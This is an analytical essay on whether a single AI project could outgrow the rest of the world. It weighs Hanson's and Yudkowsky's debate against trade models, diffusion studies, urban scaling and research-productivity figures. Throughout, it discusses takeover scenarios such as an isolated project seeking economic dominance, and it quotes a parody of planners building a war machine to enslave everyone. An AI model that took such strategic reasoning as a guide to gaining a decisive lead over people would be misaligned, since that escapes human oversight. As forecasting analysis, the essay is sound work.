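More detailed models give larger estimates of the loss. *Trade Theory with Numbers* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2013) compares several models for 40 countries. With one kind of good and a *θ* of 5, the average country would lose 4.4% of its income without trade. Dividing each economy into many industries raises the average loss to 15.3%. Also including imported inputs raises it to between 27% and 32% in most versions. The estimate for the United States rises from 1.8% to 4.4% and then to about 8%.

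Separate industries matter because a country may make most goods well and a few hardly at all. In the simplest version with many industries, the formula raises each industry's home share to the power of that industry's share of spending divided by its elasticity. Multiplying the results gives income without trade as a fraction of income with it. Suppose a country spends 95% of its income on goods it makes entirely at home. It spends the other 5% on a good with an elasticity of 1, and makes only 1% of what it buys of that good. Without trade it loses 21% of its income, more than four times what it spent on the good. If it can't make the good at all, its income in the model falls to zero, because people are assumed to spend a fixed share of their income on each good however high the price goes.

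Few real goods are that essential, but a project that makes its own computers could easily depend on one, since a missing chemical or machine can stop a whole chip factory.

Cutting off trade causes a larger loss when producers use imported inputs, because those inputs also make home goods cheaper. With a single industry, the exponent 1/*θ* becomes 1/(*θ*(1 − *α*)), where *α* is the share of production costs spent on goods from other firms. If *α* is a half, the exponent doubles, the small project's loss rises from 94% to 99.6%, and it needs eight extra doublings instead of four.

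### When a loss lasts only weeks

In a Forethought essay, Davidson argues that even if output suddenly fell to a third of its previous level, the loss could be brief if growth is fast. He uses the one-third figure as an illustration, not an estimate.

An economy that has lost two-thirds of its output must triple to recover, which takes about 1.6 doublings. That would take 36 years at the world's present growth rate of 3.1% a year, about 19 months if output doubled every year, and 11 days if it doubled every week. Davidson thinks a government might consider a few weeks of slower growth a very minor sacrifice for economic dominance.

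His own equation implies a slower recovery than that, because an economy that shrinks to a third of its size also initially grows a third as fast. It would need almost three years to recover if it had been doubling every year, and about 20 days if it had been doubling every week. Both are still short compared with 36 years, so the objection weakens his argument but doesn't refute it.

He also thinks a country could avoid a sudden fall in output by reducing its trade gradually, so that its output kept rising, but more slowly than otherwise. A country that already produced more than half of world output could also threaten to cut off trade to negotiate a deal that avoided the loss and still let it outgrow the others.

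A small project is in a weaker position because it can't threaten anyone by leaving, and its loss is brief only if it keeps growing very fast on its own. If its fast growth depended on chips, electricity and other people's research, isolation would lower its growth rate as well as its income and output, and the extra doublings needed to make up the loss would no longer take a few days.

Most trade models compare levels of income and leave out growth, so they can't show how much growth would slow without trade. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare note that many economists believe the gains from trade are much larger than these models imply, mainly because trade may encourage innovation. They call the evidence "meager and contradictory". One study found that European firms innovated more when they faced Chinese competition, while another found that American firms innovated less.

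A project might also avoid most of the loss by being less isolated. When Hanson reposted parts of his essay during the 2008 debate, a reader replied that the real worry was companies like Google, which use what the rest of the world produces but keep some of what they build for themselves, rather than isolated groups. The reader thought such a company gives up only the money it could soon make by selling its private technology, a cost it can absorb gradually. Because the company still has its suppliers and most of its sales, neither the formula nor the embargo measures what it gives up.

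## Why no firm, city or nation has outgrown the rest

A producer that stops trading suffers a one-time drop in income. If it also cuts itself off from other people's ideas, it grows more slowly for as long as the isolation lasts. Hanson's historical argument depends on this slower growth. Every innovator builds on others' advances, and others build on its advances, so a lead tends to erode before the leader gets far ahead.

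### Ideas from abroad

Economists track technology through total factor productivity, the part of a country's output that its labour and capital don't account for. A factory's total factor productivity rises when it makes more goods with the same workers and machines. *International Technology Diffusion* (Keller, 2004) surveys estimates of how much of one country's productivity growth comes from research in other countries.

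In 1995 David Coe and Elhanan Helpman related each rich country's productivity to its own past research and to its trading partners' research, giving more weight to the partners it imported more from. In the seven largest rich economies, 1% more domestic research went with 0.23% higher productivity, and 1% more foreign research with 0.06% higher productivity. Foreign research supplied about a fifth of the combined effect. In smaller rich countries the domestic effect was 0.08% and the foreign effect 0.12%, so the foreign share was 60%. These estimates are fragile, because the foreign effect shrank by more than half when Coe and Helpman allowed for a general upward trend over time.

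Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum used patents instead. Inventors have to pay for a patent in each country separately, so they mostly apply where they expect someone to use the idea. In *International technology diffusion* (1999), Eaton and Kortum inferred from these choices how ideas move between countries. They estimated that domestic research accounted for about 60% of productivity growth in the United States, 35% in Japan, and between 11% and 16% in Germany, France and Britain. An earlier version of the work, *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion* (1994), put the American figure nearer half.

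The two methods give very different estimates, perhaps because Coe and Helpman count only the flow of knowledge that rises and falls with imports. Keller concludes that foreign sources account for 90% or more of productivity growth in most countries, but he extrapolates from the pattern among rich countries to poorer ones, which publish little comparable data on research.

Suppose American productivity normally grows by 1% a year. On Eaton and Kortum's figures, it would grow by about 0.6% a year if foreign ideas stopped arriving and American research went on as before. After 30 years, the country would be about 11% less productive than it would otherwise have been, which is a serious loss but one that a country of that size could bear.

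A small producer depends on outsiders far more than a large one does. The Netherlands had 2.2% of the combined output of eight rich countries, and Keller estimated that Dutch research produced 4.7% of Dutch productivity growth. That is about twice the country's share of output, but the other 95% of the growth came from elsewhere. A project with $100 million of output is thousands of times smaller than the Netherlands.

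A secretive project wouldn't have to give up all of this, because ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves as much for everyone else. UberTool could keep its own inventions private and still read every journal. Keller gives two reasons why reading isn't enough. Part of any technology is tacit, so people pass it on by showing each other how to do things. The economist David Teece found in 1977 that even when companies moved technology to their own foreign subsidiaries, the transfer made up almost 20% of the project's cost on average. Firms also need to do their own research to understand what others have discovered. A project that read widely but met nobody would get some of the world's ideas, and probably a larger share in software, where the code contains much of the know-how.

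Ideas also spread slowly between countries. In Eaton and Kortum's estimates, an idea took about 11 years on average to spread from one of the five large economies to another. Keller adds that ideas spread about 200 times faster within a country, but that ratio is partly an assumption because Eaton and Kortum fixed the domestic speed in advance. In separate work, Keller found that the effect of foreign research halved with every 1,200 kilometres of distance, although distance mattered less by the early 1990s than in the late 1970s.

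A fixed delay matters more when growth is fast, as Davidson's 14-year example showed. An 11-year lead puts the leader only about 40% ahead at 3% growth, but about 2,000 times ahead if output doubles every year. The erosion of past leads is therefore reassuring only if imitation speeds up along with growth.

### Regions separated by rising seas

Modern countries have always exchanged ideas, so we can't use them to study the effects of complete isolation. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) tests those effects with evidence from prehistory.

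His model reduces the old feedback loop, in which more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people, to one equation:

growth rate of population = *c* × population,

where the constant *c* depends on how inventive people are and on how many more people each improvement can feed. This is the same superexponential growth as in Davidson's equation, and an isolated region with more people should pull steadily further ahead.

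Around 10,000 BC the polar ice melted, and the rising sea flooded the land bridges between the continents. This nearly ended contact between the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If these regions began with the same technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors.

When contact resumed around 1500, the regions' levels of technology ranked in order of the regions' size. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while the people of mainland Australia hunted and gathered. Tasmanians lacked even some mainland tools, such as the boomerang, the spear-thrower and the bone needle. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculated that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the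 chance of this exact order would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions and 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

He then chose *c* so that the formula gave the right population density for the Old World in 1500, and used it to predict the others.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People in 1500 (millions) | Actual people per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
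| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model is about right for Australia and Tasmania but predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. Kremer calls some of his assumptions heroic, including that land was equally good everywhere. Five regions is a small sample, and the odds of 1 in 24 assume that size is the only thing that could have put them in this order. Jared Diamond, whose work on Tasmania Kremer cites, later gave more weight to other causes in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), above all to the many wild plants and animals in Eurasia that people could domesticate.

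The Old World did outgrow everyone else. If people were spread evenly over the land in 10,000 BC, it began with about 65% of the population of these regions, and by 1500 it had about 97%. Kremer's source gives a low figure for the Americas, but even if 50 million people lived there, the Old World would have had 89%. This agrees with Davidson's conclusion that the larger bloc pulls ahead when trade stops. The Old World was the largest group of people who could learn from one another, but it covered three continents and many rival states, and its rise took more than 11,000 years.

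A small isolated group might also lose skills that it already has. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that this happened in Tasmania, where archaeological and historical evidence suggests that people gave up a series of useful technologies over about 8,000 years. In his model, each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. A typical copy falls short by an amount *α*, while luck and experiment scatter the results by an amount *β*, so a few learners do better than their teacher. In a group of *N* learners, average skill changes each generation by

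−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

With more learners, someone is more likely to surpass the teacher, and the next generation then copies that person. Below a certain population, skill declines. For a skill that is hard to learn, with *α* nine times *β*, that threshold is about 4,500 people, while for a simpler skill, with *α* seven times *β*, it is about 600. Tasmania had between 1,200 and 5,000 people, so on these invented figures it would keep the simpler skill and could well lose the harder one.

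Krist Vaesen, a philosopher, tested the model under more cautious assumptions in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) and found that it largely holds up. But Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes showed in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014) that population matters much less under a different definition of complexity, and that the available evidence can't settle which definition is right.

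The facts about Tasmania are in dispute as well. According to *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, a 2019 paper, a recent review of the archaeology found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including clothes and canoes. In the paper's experiment, people built paper planes after seeing earlier participants' designs. Those who saw one person's plane improved on it over successive rounds, but those who saw two or four did not, perhaps because they had too much to remember. Paper planes are very different from a toolkit that takes years to master, but the result does contradict the idea that having more examples to copy always helps.

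Surveys of many societies disagree on whether larger populations have more complex technology. Two systematic tests on continental populations found no effect of population size. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* did find one among Pacific islands, where the sea makes isolation easier to measure. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger groups had richer and more complex toolkits among 40 farming and herding peoples. The evidence that more people produce more technology is fairly good, and stronger than the evidence that small groups lose it. Loss also depends on imperfect copying. In Henrich's formula, skill never declines when *α* is zero, as when a computer copies a file, however small the group.

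### Why the largest city doesn't run away

If more people in contact produce more ideas, the largest cities should be the most inventive places, and they are. The physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West and their colleagues describe a city's total output of something, such as patents or wages, as

*Y* = *Y*₀*N*^*β*,

where *N* is the city's population and *Y*₀ is a constant. Here *β* is an exponent and has nothing to do with Henrich's. If *β* is 1, a city with twice the people produces twice as much. In a 2007 paper, the group estimated *β* at about 1.27 for new patents and 1.12 for total wages in American cities, so both rise more than proportionally with population. A city ten times larger would produce about 86% more patents per person and pay wages about 32% higher. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2010), in *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations*, argue that a fair ranking should therefore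 compare each city with what its size predicts, because simple figures per head flatter large cities.

Popular accounts often mistakenly put the increase in income per person at 15% for each doubling of a city's population. An exponent of 1.15 implies about 11%.

Part of this advantage comes from who moves to large cities. *Urban scaling and the regional divide*, a study of Swedish population registers, attributes only about half of the wage effect to contact between people. The rest reflects the kinds of people who live there, because large cities draw highly productive workers away from smaller places. A city that closed itself to newcomers would lose that supply of workers.

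The remaining advantage is also too small to produce a runaway. Under Davidson's equation, an economy ten times larger grows ten times as fast. If instead a city's total output scales with its population to the power of 1.15, and its growth rate is proportional to its output per person, a city ten times larger grows only 1.4 times as fast. If the smaller city grew by 1% a year and the larger one by 1.4%, the ratio between their sizes would take more than 170 years to double. The formula also comes from comparing different cities at one time, and a single city may not follow it as it grows. Keuschnigg (2019), in *Scaling trajectories of cities*, tracked wages in 73 Swedish labour markets from 1990 to 2012 and found that accelerating growth was highly robust only in the dominant cities. That is some evidence that the richest cities pull ahead, but Stockholm's economy has not come to dwarf the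 rest of Sweden's.

Higher wages in a great city attract newcomers, who bid up rents until moving there is no longer worthwhile. Much of the city's gain therefore goes to its landowners, who can spend it anywhere. Firms also open branches elsewhere, and workers who leave take what they have learned with them.

In *Is The City-ularity Near?* (2010), a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson parodied the intelligence explosion by imagining one for cities. He estimated that land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, and that the area's real estate made up more than 30% of the value of all real estate in rich countries. Any other 50-mile square could be worth as much if people expected to have the same neighbors there. In his parody, some geniuses discover a deep mathematical theory of cities and use it to design a vastly better one. They charge trillions for the right to live there, put the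 money into better theories and better cities, and finally build a war machine and enslave everyone. Hanson wrote that nobody worries about this because nobody believes in such a theory. Cities work well by "getting lots of details right", and people improve them gradually because they never understand enough to redesign the whole. He thinks the same is true of minds.

The 30% figure is probably far too high, though the joke doesn't depend on it. Hanson assumed that land makes up a third of the value of real estate, but a commenter on Overcoming Bias put land's share above four fifths in New York City. At four fifths, the area's share of rich countries' real estate would be about 11%.

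Other commenters disputed the comparison between AIs and cities. They argued that building a better city means moving millions of tons of material and persuading millions of people to relocate, so even a brilliant design brings benefits slowly, and living there makes its planners only a little cleverer. A better AI, they said, could be copied easily and might design the next one. One reply was that an AI design is no more useful alone than a city plan, because it needs hardware and people who bring it problems. Another pointed to New Songdo, a city that developers built from scratch in South Korea, where investors were willing to pay for a new city but nobody knew how to make a dramatically better one.

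The critics have the stronger argument about speed, because nobody has to move house to use a program. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users about two months after its launch in late 2022. Whether minds improve mainly through details is a separate question. Byrnes's argument from the small genome is in effect a claim that a powerful theory of minds exists, and the example of New York doesn't disprove it.

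One actor can outgrow the rest by innovating only if its innovation rises faster than its size, so that growing makes it grow faster still. It also has to keep the gains, either by keeping its methods private or by charging enough for them. Innovation in cities rises modestly faster than size, but cities mostly don't keep the gains, since nobody owns a city's ideas. A firm can own its ideas, so it might keep more of the gains.

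### Research inside one firm

The economists Wesley Cohen and Steven Klepper reviewed the evidence on firm size and research in 1996. Within an industry, research spending rises roughly in proportion to a firm's size, but larger firms seem to produce fewer patents and innovations for each research dollar.

Cohen and Klepper argued that large firms get less from each research dollar because more projects are worth funding at their scale, not because they waste money. A method that cuts costs by 1% saves $10 million a year for a firm with costs of $1 billion, but only $100,000 for a firm with costs of $10 million, so only the large firm will pay $1 million for the research. Because the large firm also funds projects with smaller expected improvements, its average result per dollar is lower even if its researchers are just as good. Patents per research dollar are also an imperfect measure, since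 small firms do a good deal of research that their accounts don't record as such.

Even so, a firm that produces less innovation per dollar as it grows lacks the feedback that runaway growth needs. Universities might be an exception. *Universities Scale Like Cities* finds that citations to a university's papers rise more than proportionally with the number of papers it publishes, with exponents close to those for cities. But citations measure how much other people use the research, a benefit the university shares with everyone.

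In a 1994 paper, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied memory chips made between 1974 and 1992, an industry in which costs fall as producers gain experience. They found that a firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as it did when another firm made one. But its rivals together usually make more chips than it does, and a firm with a quarter of total output would learn as much from them as from itself. Firms also learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, contrary to most of the studies that Keller surveyed. Experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next, so a leader had to rebuild its lead every few years.

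Research on profits has found a similar pattern. Robert Wiggins and Timothy Ruefli followed thousands of firms in 40 industries over 25 years and reported in 2002 that only a very small minority had done significantly better than their competitors, and very rarely for long. This is the best evidence here for Hanson's view, but a firm taking over the world would be a rare exception by definition, and the sample included none.

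More recent evidence fits his view less well. Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal, economists at the OECD, compared the most productive 5% of firms in each industry with the rest. In manufacturing, the leaders' productivity grew by about 2.8% a year between 2001 and 2013, and everyone else's by about 0.6%, so the gap widened by roughly 30% in 12 years. The firms in the top 5% change over time, so this doesn't show that any particular firm pulled away, but it suggests that ideas spread from the best firms to the others more slowly than they used to.

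### The species that did outgrow the rest

Yudkowsky's example of a lead that did not erode is the one humans gained over other species. His November 2008 post "Surprised by Brains" imagines two observers who have never seen intelligence before, arguing about what newly evolved humans might do with brains and language. One doubts that brains could be much faster than natural selection. Humans went on to spread across the planet and displace many other species, without trading their discoveries with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky's reply implies that this should not have happened if the objection from trade were a general law.

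Hanson answered that humans had taken over through shared culture. A person alone isn't much better equipped than other animals, but people can learn from one another, so useful techniques survive their inventors and later generations add to them. On this view, the human takeover supports his position, because the advantage came from exchange within a very large group.

Henrich's later work supports this. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich describes European explorers who were stranded in unfamiliar places and usually starved with food all around them. They were as intelligent as the local people but lacked the knowledge that locals had built up over many generations.

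The timing supports Hanson as well. Kremer puts population growth between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC at less than 0.00073% a year, so the population took at least 95,000 years to double. From 10,000 BC to 1990, the population rose from about 4 million to 5.3 billion, while brains changed very little. If the new brain had been enough to cause an explosion, it should have come much earlier.

But this doesn't explain why chimpanzees were left out. Human brains are about three times as heavy as chimpanzee brains, and the two lines separated about six million years ago. In that time humans also evolved language and a habit of teaching, without which culture can't accumulate. Hanson is probably right that culture produced most of the growth, and Yudkowsky is right that a change in brains decided who could take part in it. Humans shared ideas among themselves, and no rival species could copy those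 ideas, so the species had both properties that a runaway needs.

For AI, it matters whether the leader's rivals would be more like other people, who can copy one another's innovations, or more like chimpanzees, which cannot copy ours. In the 2008 debate, Hanson called this the key point and said he was still waiting for a clear argument on it. He asked why other AIs would not soon copy an innovation that one AI discovered. Yudkowsky thought that AIs with different designs might find it hard to use one another's improvements. Today's rival labs are much more alike than humans and chimpanzees are. Their researchers read the same papers and move between employers, and nearly all of their language models use some version of the transformer.

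## How much of the world's innovation one project could produce

If rivals can copy what a leader publishes or sells, a project that wants to outgrow them has to keep innovating faster than all of them together. Hanson put this at the centre of his 2014 reply to Bostrom, asking what would let one small project innovate so much faster when everyone else is already trying to innovate as well as they can.

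### Thousands of modules

Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many kinds. He thinks a brain has many modules, each good at a small job, and that most tasks use many of them at once. That would explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Even if the quality of each module varied independently, a person would get similar scores on two tests that used many of the same modules.

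Hanson saw software the same way. Programmers build modules, combine them and sell access to the result. Much of their work is remaking old modules for slightly different settings, because programs tend to break outside the conditions they were written for. A system that could do most of what people do would need thousands of good modules, and one much better than people at innovating would need thousands of better ones. Hanson thought this was far more innovation than a project the size of those that made nuclear weapons or rockets could produce.

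He considered a shortcut, in which a project specializes in innovation itself and finds a theory of learning that improves everything at once, but he doubted that there was much theory to find. He also thought feedback would help less than people expect, because if better software speeds up programmers outside the project nearly as much as those inside it, the project gains little on the world. He compared the hope to that of someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and that it involves iron and coal, and who might picture a blacksmith forging himself an industry.

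The premise about modules has held up poorly in one respect. Language models get their many abilities from one training process applied to one design, rather than from separate modules for subjects such as French and tax law. Hanson said there was no single place to improve intelligence, but something close to one exists. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the two men's predictions some 15 years after the debate, points out that a better transformer would help with speech, images and text alike. The review nevertheless counts this in Hanson's favour, because an improvement that helps with every task is also useful to every lab.

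### The advantage a project would need

Hanson didn't calculate how much more productive the project would have to be to match the innovation of everyone else combined. Suppose that innovation is proportional to research effort, and that the project has a share *s* of the world's research effort and gets no ideas from outside. It would then have to get (1 − *s*)/*s* times as much innovation from each dollar as everyone else does. A project with 0.1% of world research would have to be 999 times as productive.

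Researchers also duplicate one another's work, and ten teams that race to the same discovery add only one discovery to the world's stock. If output rises only with effort to the power *q*, where *q* is less than 1, the required advantage is

((1 − *s*)/*s*)^*q*.

With *q* at a half, output rises with the square root of effort, and 999 falls to about 32.

Economists don't agree on *q*. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use 1 in their main calculations and three quarters as a check. Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation, Reallocation, and Growth*, use a half for individual firms, in line with studies of how patents respond to research spending. But applying a single-firm figure to the whole world makes the project's task look too easy. If the project had 999 rivals of its own size, each with square-root returns but working on different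 problems, their results would add up in full, and the project would again have to be 999 times as productive. A half is right only if researchers worldwide duplicate one another's work enough to produce square-root returns overall. Three quarters is therefore the safer guess, and it means the project would have to be 178 times as productive.

World research spending will reach $3.4 trillion in 2026, according to a forecast by the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) reported in The Straits Times' *AI driving up innovation investment, says UN* (2026). WIPO staff put the 2024 total at $2.87 trillion, about 2% of world output, in *End of Year Edition* (Bonaglia, Rivera León and colleagues, 2025). The two totals probably use different price levels, since Xinhua's *AI reshapes innovation investment as deep-science startups boom* (2026) gives real growth of only a little over 3.3%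 for 2025. R&D World's *2026 Global R&D Funding Forecast* (2026) gives $4.43 trillion for the 40 largest research economies alone. An error of a third in the total would change the results below by about a third, which is small compared with the differences between the rows.

Technology companies have the largest corporate research budgets. Alphabet and Meta together spend nearly as much on research as the ten largest drugmakers combined, according to R&D World. Alphabet spent $49.3 billion in 2024, according to its accounts. Frontier labs such as OpenAI don't publish audited accounts, but The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. That is an annual rate of $13.4 billion, and the lab probably spends much more now. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, spent about 0.4% of American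 output in its peak year, according to a 2009 Congressional Research Service study. The same share today would be $131 billion.

| Project | Share of world research | Advantage needed, *q* = 1 | *q* = ¾ | *q* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small project, $100 million | 0.003% | 34,000 | 2,500 | 184 |
| Project with 0.1% | 0.1% | 999 | 178 | 32 |
| OpenAI, 2025 rate | 0.4% | 253 | 63 | 16 |
| Alphabet, 2024 | 1.5% | 68 | 24 | 8 |
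| Manhattan Project's share of US output | 3.8% | 25 | 11 | 5 |
| All research in the United States | 27% | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

A project that can use what others publish needs a smaller productivity advantage to keep pace with them. If it can use 90% of outside ideas, it has to replace only the missing tenth, so with 0.1% of the world's research effort it would keep pace at about 100 times normal productivity. If it can use all of them, it keeps pace without doing any research of its own, and anything it adds in secret puts it ahead. But to advance twice as fast as everyone else, it would again have to match their whole output, which would take 999 times normal productivity.

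It may also be better to compare a lab with the AI field than with the world's whole research budget, because drug trials and car design do nothing to help a rival build a better AI. Venture capitalists put 53% of their $510 billion into AI companies in 2025, or about $270 billion. This is only a rough guide to the size of the field, since not all of it pays for research and it leaves out large technology companies' own spending. A lab that spends $13.4 billion has 5% of that sum and needs an advantage of 19, or 9 if *q* is three quarters. That advantage would be enough only to lead in AI. To outgrow the economy, the lab's AI would also have to be good at drug trials and car design.

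Hanson saw no reason to expect a small project to have a huge advantage. In the passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser reprints, Hanson writes that believers in a local explosion often assume that the world spends far too little on innovation, that a few geniuses produce most progress, and that the modest extra pay of clever people understates how much more they could do in AI research. He denies each of these. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites support a much weaker case than his flat assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed. Hanson also says little in the passage about an AI that raises its own research productivity, which might reach a large multiple in steps.

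### Ten insights or ten thousand

Yudkowsky thought a handful of insights separated the AI of 2008 from a superhuman one. According to the review of the debate, he put the number at "about ten" and allowed that only one or two might be important. Hanson expected it to take thousands of insights, most of them small.

The number of insights matters because it affects how far apart rival teams will be. If equally strong teams find insights at random, each team's count will typically differ from the average by about the square root of the average. If the average is ten, most teams will have between seven and thirteen, and a lucky one can easily be 30% above average. If it is 10,000, most teams will be within 100 of the average, or 1%. Yudkowsky's figure of ten insights therefore implies large gaps even between equally strong teams.

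Hanson's evidence for many small steps comes partly from citations. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he cites a paper in *Science* that divided each article's citations by the average for its discipline and year, and found the same distribution in most disciplines. Hanson reasoned that if progress in one field came in unusually large lumps, its citations would be lumpier too. He proposed this as a test of recent machine learning and expected the field to look normal. He also noted that the test wouldn't work if researchers cite a field's best papers most regardless of how much better they are, because every field would then have the same distribution.

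In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with a group that studies AI forecasting, Hanson said that the largest jumps in the performance of the best locomotive since about 1800 make up a small part of the total gain. A big idea usually needs many small ones before it works well. In the same interview he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks much too long. Progress in small steps can still be fast if the steps come quickly.

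AI Impacts, the interviewers' organization, reached a similar view on jumps. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier pace. The paper finds no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than in technologies in general, where such jumps are very rare, but it leaves the question open.

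One reader of Hanson's post on citations objected that the first nuclear bomb depended on many small improvements, none of which produced an explosion by itself. Together they raised the maximum yield from nothing to 22 kilotons. This is a good objection because it shows that small steps in research can lead to a sudden jump in what the product can do. It gives less support to the idea that the jump stays with one project, because the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, with help from spies.

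Another reader, replying to the 2014 post, argued that the largest gains come from asking a new question rather than building better parts. The reader cited Ignaz Semmelweis, who cut deaths in a maternity ward by making doctors wash their hands, and Malcolm McLean, who reorganized shipping around a standard metal box. Both ideas were simple and very valuable, but most doctors rejected Semmelweis's advice for decades, and ports took many years to rebuild for the container.

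Yudkowsky's favourite case was AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind announced in October 2017. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and beat the earlier versions that had studied them. Yudkowsky thought this showed how quickly a well-designed program could succeed without centuries of human knowledge. Hanson replied that one large earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen, though he would take two in a row more seriously. Facebook also reproduced the feat about seven months later, releasing a program that used much the same method and beat leading professionals.

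### Byrnes's simple core

Byrnes thinks a much larger jump will come once someone finds the simple, brain-like algorithm that he believes language models lack. His example in *Foom & Doom 1* is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million repeating units. He thinks these units all run more or less the same learning algorithm. Hanson expects thousands of modules that somebody has to improve, whereas Byrnes expects one learner that builds its own. He notes that a person can learn industrial design without anyone running a research project to adapt the brain.

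Byrnes estimates that once this kind of AI does anything impressive, making it superintelligent would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, language models cross the same gap after millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the change to take at most two years of calendar time, and possibly less than a week if one training run crosses the whole gap. Most of this would happen without the AI improving itself, which would only shorten an already short period.

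If Byrnes is right, the calculation above loses most of its force, because the world's other research spending would be going into the wrong kind of AI. The project would also have little need for customers, which answers Hanson's point that an isolated project gives up revenue it needs. Byrnes expects the computing to be so cheap that the developers would have no reason to rush to sell anything, and their engineers' time would be better spent improving the system.

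Byrnes admits that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that people could have made years earlier. The exceptions he gives are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also notes that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, despite a million-dollar prize, so a valuable idea can remain undiscovered for a long time even if it turns out to be simple.

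The brain proves that a powerful general learner is possible, but not that 30 person-years would be enough to perfect one, and nobody knows how the cortex works. The comparison with people also leaves out shared culture, which Hanson credited for the human takeover. Byrnes cites Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children invented without adults to teach it, as evidence that brains can create knowledge from scratch, but this example supports Hanson. The children invented the language only after new schools brought many of them together, and those who had grown up isolated at home had only simple gestures.

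The low requirements Byrnes estimates would also apply to rivals. He expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train such a system once the method is known, and a rival would need no more than 30 person-years of research to follow. So the first team's lead would depend on keeping the method secret or finishing very quickly.

A commenter who expects slower progress gave about a 3% chance to scenarios like a small team with less computing power than 32 leading AI chips of the time going from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-funded group had built powerful AI. The commenter also thought the huge investment in AI was modest evidence against the view that a small team in a basement could do this, because the view that progress would be gradual had predicted that investment and the basement view had not.

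### What made language models better

The history of deep learning gives some evidence on both disputes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as using better algorithms or data to reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability. One estimate is that software progress reduced this compute 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. According to the review of the debate, the compute that developers used for their training runs doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, or quadrupled each year. If those rates are typical, growth in training compute accounts for about 60% of the combined improvement, measured in doublings.

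The share is probably higher, because many software gains depend on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and the team estimated that others in the literature added less than another tenfold. That leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained. The team's summary, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the gain to innovations that help more as compute grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also describes many past improvements as dependent on scale.

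Byrnes discusses these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) and names two such innovations. One was the move in 2017 and 2018 from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the other was a 2022 correction to how developers balanced a model's size against the amount of text it learned from. If the transformer were twice as efficient as the LSTM on 2018 computers and 20 times as efficient on 2025 computers, a standard estimate would show a tenfold software gain over those seven years even if nobody had invented anything in that time.

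Yudkowsky was right that one idea could matter more than all the small ones, as the transformer has, but its benefits came only as hardware got cheaper and developers bought more of it, as Hanson expected. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a mind as capable as a person's might run on a desktop computer of the time, and no current system comes close to that. Hanson was seriously wrong to think that Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, was a promising route to AI, since language models have made it largely irrelevant.

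A small team may miss ideas that only work at large scale, because they hardly show up in small experiments. It also can't exploit the ones it does notice. Byrnes thinks the 2022 correction took years partly because finding the mistake required a series of very large training runs.

Apart from the transformer and that correction, he estimates that changes to the core learning method have made training perhaps ten times more efficient since 2018. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained for about $73. Nanochat matches GPT-2, which cost OpenAI roughly $43,000 to train in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, more efficient use of the machines 2.5, and better data 8. He says he has no experience training language models, and the split is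 rough.

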